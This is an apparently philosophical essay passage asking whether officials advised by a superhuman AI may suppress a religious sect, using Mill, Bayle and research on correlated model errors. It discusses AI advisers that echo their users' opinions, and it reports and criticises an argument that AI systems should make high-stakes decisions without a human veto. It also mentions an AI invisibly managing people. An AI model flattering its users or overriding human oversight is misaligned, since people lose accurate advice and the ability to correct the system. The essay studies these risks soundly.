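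The officials can test whether the system only repeats its users' opinions. One of them can ask the question without revealing his own opinion, or get one of the sect's elders to ask it. If the system only repeats opinions, it will give the elder a different answer. But neither test will detect a mistake that the system makes for everyone. To rule that out, the officials need to compare its past answers with the truth, which they can do for questions about fevers but not for questions about what daughters owe their fathers.

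### Has the AI already heard the other side?

The officials have a good reply to Mill, who wanted them to listen to everything that could be said against them. They say the AI has read every issue of the sect's newspaper, made a better case for the sect than its elders ever did, and found the flaw in that case, so reopening the debate with a village printer would add nothing.

For the teaching about prayer, this is nearly right, because the evidence comes from medical trials rather than from arguments with the sect.

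For the teaching about daughters, the officials have only the AI's report that it answered the objections. Mill's reply to the Catholic practice of letting trusted priests read heretical books applies here too, since the people who raised the objections get no chance to show where the answers fail. OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematical manuscripts one day after making them public, which it could do because the mistakes were the kind a reader can point to. A ministry that closes the newspaper before announcing that the AI has refuted it will not learn of such mistakes, even if the AI made very few.

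The AI also cannot have weighed objections that nobody has thought of yet. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), which argues that democracy and markets will remain the best institutions even in a world of advanced AI, makes a related point about prices. An AI planner might be very good at combining information, but much of the information an economy needs is knowledge that people cannot put into words, and some of it may not exist until people face a real choice. Similarly, a grandfather in the sect may discover his best objection to the state school only after his granddaughter has spent a term there.

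A ban would also make the AI a worse adviser. Developers train AI systems largely on what people write, so if the ban stops the sect from publishing, later versions of the system the officials rely on will learn less about the sect's side of the argument.

Mill's demand that people earn their confidence therefore still applies to the assured actor, most strongly on moral questions. It doesn't rule out suppression in every case. Officials who had tested their AI adviser for years against free critics might be entitled to 99 per cent confidence, and whether suppression was justified would then depend on how *C* compared with *G*.

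### Choosing, questioning and interpreting the adviser

Catholics who accepted an infallible pope still had to recognise him, work out which of his statements were infallible, and apply them to particular cases. Similarly, officials with a superhuman AI have to choose a system, decide what to ask it, and interpret its answers.

They are likely to err by choosing advisers that already agree with them. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, observes that politicians today pick advisers who broadly share their worldview and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is mistaken. Forethought expects people to have a similar choice among superintelligent advisers with different training and personalities. A ministry that has disliked the sect for ten years could easily find one that shares its view.

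The answer also depends on the question the officials ask. If they ask how much harm the sect does, an honest system could list the harms accurately without mentioning that the sect visits the dying. They would have to ask what the sect does better than they do, and people who are sure that it is worthless seldom think to ask that.

Interpretation may be the hardest step if the AI's abilities really do far exceed ours. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines people who serve the wishes of ants. In one of his stories, the people may only give the ants information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, though the ants sometimes cannot avoid the predators. The people cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the colonies. In another story, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences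 decides what the ants would want if they could understand space travel, and its members disagree.

Conitzer considers how we could instruct a superintelligent AI when it has options that our concepts don't fit. The same difficulty would affect its advice. If its reasons for a conclusion about the sect had no equivalent in human terms, it would have to give the officials an approximation in words like "harm" and "duty", and they would close the schools based on that approximation. As with the Pope, even if the AI never made a mistake, the officials could be no surer of what to do than of their own judgement in choosing, questioning and interpreting it.

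### Five powers, each with an AI that agrees with it

Bayle's argument against persecution starts from every church's belief that it is the true one. Suppose the officials' government is one of five neighbouring powers with incompatible doctrines about religion and the family, and each has an AI that assures it its doctrine is true. At most one doctrine can be true, so at least four of the powers are mistaken. Someone who knows only that each power has such an AI should therefore give the powers, on average, no more than a one in five chance of being right.

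The officials will answer that their system is better than the others, but it would have to be much better to justify 90 per cent confidence in their doctrine. If exactly one of the five doctrines is true and the four rivals to theirs are equally likely, theirs must be 36 times as likely as each rival. Their system may be that much better, but officials in the other four capitals make the same claim for theirs, and at most one of the five claims can be true.

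Rival advisers of this kind are plausible. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that compared leading models' judgements of 116 short moral scenarios with those of a representative sample of Americans. Models from different developers gave systematically different weights to values such as care, loyalty and authority. Each developer's larger and more capable models were further from the American answers than its smaller ones. The more capable models might be getting closer to a truth that the public has missed, or they might only be getting further from public opinion. Either way, the study gives no reason to assume that more capable systems will return to what people already agree on.

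Bayle's argument also concerns the rule a persecutor has to adopt, since every church would claim a right to persecute that belonged only to the true one. If a state may suppress a doctrine whenever its AI has shown it to be false, all five states may start persecuting at once. If a state may do so only when its AI is really right, all five will still start, because each thinks it meets the condition. Even the one state that is right cannot state a rule that allows it to persecute without leading the others to persecute too.

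A test that the rivals accept would change this. Hostile governments can check the same Lean proof, or repeat the same trial of a fever drug, without trusting each other's AIs. No such test exists for what daughters owe their fathers. Until one does, a government assured by an AI is in the same position as a church that is sure of its revelation.

The argument is partly prudential, since a ruler who persecutes may one day be persecuted. A power nobody could resist would have no such fear. Some writers on the long-term future worry that advanced AI could create such a power and permanently lock in its values. Goldstein and Salib reply that no entity in history has had the uncontested military and economic dominance this would require, and that elections, divided powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent it. Their reply is reassuring only while those institutions work. The part of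 Bayle's argument about the rule doesn't depend on fear of retaliation, and it holds even if all five sides are completely certain.

### If the advisers agree

All five systems might give the officials the same answer, that the sect is wrong. If each system were right 95 per cent of the time and they made their mistakes independently, officials who began 80 per cent sure should then put the odds that they are right at nearly ten million to one. But the calculation depends on the mistakes being independent, and the evidence is against that.

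*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

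Forecasts show the same pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, against a usual 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Spiro calls them in effect "a single oracle with noise". Developers have since replaced these models, but more recent work has also found that models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98 per cent, so a ministry that followed the majority would often have rejected a correct answer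 from another model.

Agreement between models is still some evidence that they are right. As *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out, two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. In the tests in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models was unanimously wrong on only 4 of 198 problems, and each time the models had shared a convention or an assumption. If a false view of the sect won unanimous support 2 per cent of the time and a true one 90 per cent, unanimity should raise the officials' confidence from 80 to over 99 per cent. Their confidence would stay below the 90 per cent threshold only if a false view won unanimous support more than four-ninths as often as a true one.

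That is hard to believe of chemistry but easier to believe of morals, where nobody can measure it because there is no list of right answers to mark the models against. Spiro suggests that models share errors partly because their developers train them on much of the same text. He also found that the pattern of the models' errors was close to that of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed, though he could compare only five subject areas. If somebody had trained five models on everything in print in 1500, all five would probably have agreed that the sun goes round the Earth. Today's models could likewise agree on the wrong answer to a moral question if nearly all published writing gets it wrong, and the sect's newspaper might be one of the few places to find the other view.

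Agreement between AI systems is stronger evidence when the systems differ more. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), mixing models from different families made their errors more varied and their agreement more informative. So the officials would learn little from asking five systems trained on the same libraries. They would learn more if a model that the sect's own scholars had trained on their scriptures reached the ministry's conclusion about daughters.

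### Who may decide

Mill wrote that censors have no authority to decide the question for all mankind, and his objection was not only that they might be wrong. Locke had likewise denied that a ruler with the true religion could impose it. Neither claim weakens when the officials become certain, and recent philosophers have developed versions that apply to a superhuman adviser.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) collects several arguments that knowing better does not give someone the right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund calls the opposite inference the "expert/boss fallacy". A nutritionist may be right about everything you eat and still have no right to lock your kitchen. Daniel Viehoff argues that one can reject rule by experts without doubting their expertise. By these arguments, the AI has made the officials better informed about the sect but has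 not expanded the powers of their office.

Joseph Raz offers an assured actor a more promising argument. He holds that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. People need not understand its reasoning, because they can look at its record. If a superhuman system had been right about fevers for twenty years, the sect's members might take better care of their children by following its medical advice. But Rost notes that Raz limits this to cases where people can judge the authority's performance for themselves, which they cannot do when its directive is about a daughter's duties.

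The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of anyone with the power to interfere in your life at will, whether or not they use it. By this standard, people with a kind master are still unfree, and a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate people who could not effectively contest its decisions. Rost tests the idea of giving such a system a limited role in government against six requirements and thinks it fails four. He expects that better design could keep the system within its limits and make the institution resilient, which would fix two of the failures. The other two would need new political theory, because nobody has explained how to justify decisions to citizens who cannot follow the reasons, or how to protect them from domination by something permanently more capable than they are.

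In the sect's case, the officials give the orders and the AI only advises them, so the members could in principle still contest the decision with human beings. That may not help them much in practice. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) asks who would be qualified to resist a judgement that people deem superintelligent. An elder who objects to an ordinary minister can say that the minister has misunderstood. If the minister can reply that the wisest mind in existence agrees with him, the elder may still get a legal hearing but have no chance of changing anyone's mind there.

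Two Cambridge philosophers, Price and Vold, imagine AI systems that are right about how people should behave and guide them so skilfully that nobody notices the restrictions. They ask whether we want "a life in a well-curated moral zoo", but they also point out that losing the freedom to behave badly is sometimes progress, as when governments stopped people from keeping slaves or putting children to work in factories. An assured official could say that his case is like those. The comparison would be fair if he were stopping a father from locking up his daughter, but it is much weaker if he closes a newspaper for saying that she should obey her father.

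Confidence in the doctrine affects this argument the least. An AI could still undermine it by persuading the officials that they do have the authority, since that is a moral belief like any other. But the officials would then need warrant for that belief, and the sect and the other four powers would be right to ask for it.

### Whether moral agreement would justify less restraint

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. On this view, every past society made terrible moral errors, so ours is probably making some too. Well-designed AI systems could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and could think for longer about what is right. If they only gave advice, people would ignore it when it was unwelcome, which is when it would matter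 most.

Bentham's Bulldog also answers the argument from authority. We already hand power to elected representatives, we do not let children vote, and nobody thinks people ignorant of cancer must have a say in which treatments to develop. On many moral views, what matters is how good the decisions are. Giving people a veto over a much wiser system would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. If people do have a strong claim to decide for themselves, a wise system would know this and leave them alone. The decisions would also affect future digital minds, which might outnumber humans by billions to one.

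Unlike chess players, the officials and the sect disagree about what counts as winning. The appeal to enormous future stakes has the same structure as the Inquisitor's reasoning, because once *G* is large enough, no harm to living people can outweigh it. The appeal can still be right, since some stakes really are enormous, but that depends entirely on whether the estimate of the stakes is correct.

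Bentham's Bulldog does not propose silencing anyone, and the essay's conditions for a handover would make silencing people difficult. People should first have strong evidence that the systems are not pursuing hidden aims. The systems should have done well on smaller decisions and should keep changing their values in response to new arguments. If the handover comes early, people should be able to reverse it. Governments might also act only on plans that the leading models of rival companies all accept, with investigators checking for collusion. This safeguard would work better against one company's narrow values than against an error shared by all the companies' models. The requirement that the systems stay open to new arguments also means that somebody must be free to make them.

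Much of the case depends on whether better reasoning leads everyone to the same moral conclusions. Forethought found that a "surprising number of readers" of its drafts thought that even a global dictatorship might turn out well, because the dictator would work out what was truly valuable and come to want it. Forethought disagrees. It argues that if there are moral truths, most people may find them alien, and may avoid learning them or learn them without acting on them. If there are none, people who begin with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Some will also limit their reflection by asking their advisers to work out the implications of a faith without questioning it. The sect's elders would probably do this, and so might the ministry.

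Leibo and colleagues, in *Societal and technological progress*, call the disputed assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence and treat it as optional and doubtful. They worry that AI systems built to a single moral standard will provoke resistance and destabilise institutions. Lehrer (2025), in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*, similarly argues that ethical intelligence requires competing virtues to coexist.

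Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful about moral progress, but they expect it to come from liberal institutions. A moral visionary can avoid unwelcome truths by isolating himself, but his ideas may then die with him. If he wants followers, he has to talk to people, and they may change his mind. Goldstein and Salib admit that this favours truth only if open exchange rewards true ideas over catchy ones. If they are right, a sect that preaches in the market square is more likely to change than one the ministry has driven indoors.

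Suppose free people with different advisers did come to agree about daughters. Mill would have welcomed it, and the officials would have almost nobody left to suppress, so *G* would be very small. If most people still resisted the AI's conclusion, the officials would have no agreement to appeal to. The hard case is a small sect that holds out after nearly everyone else has agreed. Its members would probably be wrong, but the officials would still have to show that silencing so few people did more good than harm, and that the majority's agreement gave officials the right to do it.

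### Facts, moral claims and the weighing of harms

How much an AI's assurance weakens the case for restraint therefore depends on what the assurance is about. On the teaching about prayer and medicine, the officials can be entitled to a confidence close to 100 per cent. They can check the system's answers, and so can the sect's elders and the other powers, which removes most of Bayle's and Mill's arguments. The remaining reasons to let the sect print the teaching are the harm that a ban would do and the limit on what officials may decide for others. With a dangerous enough teaching, those might not be sufficient. If children were dying because of the newspaper, *G* would be far larger than it is for an eccentric view of fathers.

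The arguments from warrant and from rival certainties still apply almost fully to the question of what daughters owe their fathers, because nobody can check the AI on that question in a way that the other side has reason to accept. After one conversation with an AI, an official may feel as sure about this question as about how to treat a fever, but be entitled to much less confidence about it.

Certainty about the doctrine does not correct errors in the estimates of *G*, *L* and *C*. Suppose officials are 99 per cent sure about the doctrine, and the AI tells them that *C* is 0.5. They expect a result of +0.4 and close the schools. If *C* was really 1, the true expected result was −0.1, and they made a mistake even though they were right about what the sect teaches.

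A superhuman forecaster would help with part of this, for instance by predicting how many families would leave the country, but forecasts do not settle how much each harm should count. Goldstein and Salib's argument about error correction applies here. They say voters do not have to know the best policy in advance, as long as they can tell when things are going badly and remove the government. They think this matters more in a future with advanced AI, when governments will face greater uncertainty and a bad policy might last much longer, for example under a long-lived dictator. But voters can tell that things are going badly only if people are free to say so. An assured government that closes a school can still find out that this was a mistake, though it may not if it has also closed the newspapers.

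### An adviser that counsels restraint

So far the AI has agreed with the officials, but it might disagree. If they are 80 per cent sure that the teaching is false, and an independent adviser who is right 95 per cent of the time tells them that it is true, their confidence should fall to about 17 per cent. It should fall just as far if the adviser is the system that repeats its users' opinions half the time, because that system contradicts them only when it is judging independently. The officials should therefore discount its agreement heavily and give its disagreement full weight, though most people are inclined to do the opposite.

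An AI could also agree that the sect is wrong and advise the officials to leave it alone. Officials who accepted its judgement of the doctrine would need a reason to reject its advice on the schools. Without one, they would be using the AI to support a decision they had already made, rather than trusting its judgement.

Schwitzgebel proposes that developers aim for superintelligent systems that are humble, cautious and unwilling to act alone. A system could know more than everyone else and still be humble. His example is a professor teaching Kant, who could out-argue any undergraduate and can still admit that a student may be right about a passage. The professor can keep this attitude by imagining another expert who disagrees. A superintelligent AI could similarly imagine an equally capable system that had reached the opposite conclusion.

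Besides the system's doubts, his case for caution rests on an objection to standard ways of reasoning about consequences, which he says make everyone "a decider for the world". If one person can bring about an outcome alone, it may happen even when 99 people in a hundred think it a bad idea. The five powers face the same danger. Suppose any one of them could shut down a newspaper that circulates in all five countries, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrongly assured that it should. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 23 per cent. A system that first sought the approval of others, including AI systems with different goals, would greatly reduce that risk.

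It is doubtful that governments would want such an adviser. In one of the experiments described earlier, people found the chatbot that judged their claims on the merits less satisfying than the others. A ministry that wants to close the schools can look for a system less likely to object, and a company may build one to win the ministry's business.

Humility can also go wrong. Besides the professor, Schwitzgebel offers a model from Daoism, as he interprets it. A Daoist superintelligence might value human life as a nature lover values wild animals, and let it take its sometimes painful course. A reader objected in the comments below the essay that this could turn into managing people invisibly, and later added that it would give the system an almost unlimited licence to experiment on them. The same reader preferred the professor's attitude, because he takes the student's objection seriously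 and tries to see what is true in it. An official who protected the sect as a rare species might never close its schools, but he would not consider whether anything printed in its newspaper was true.
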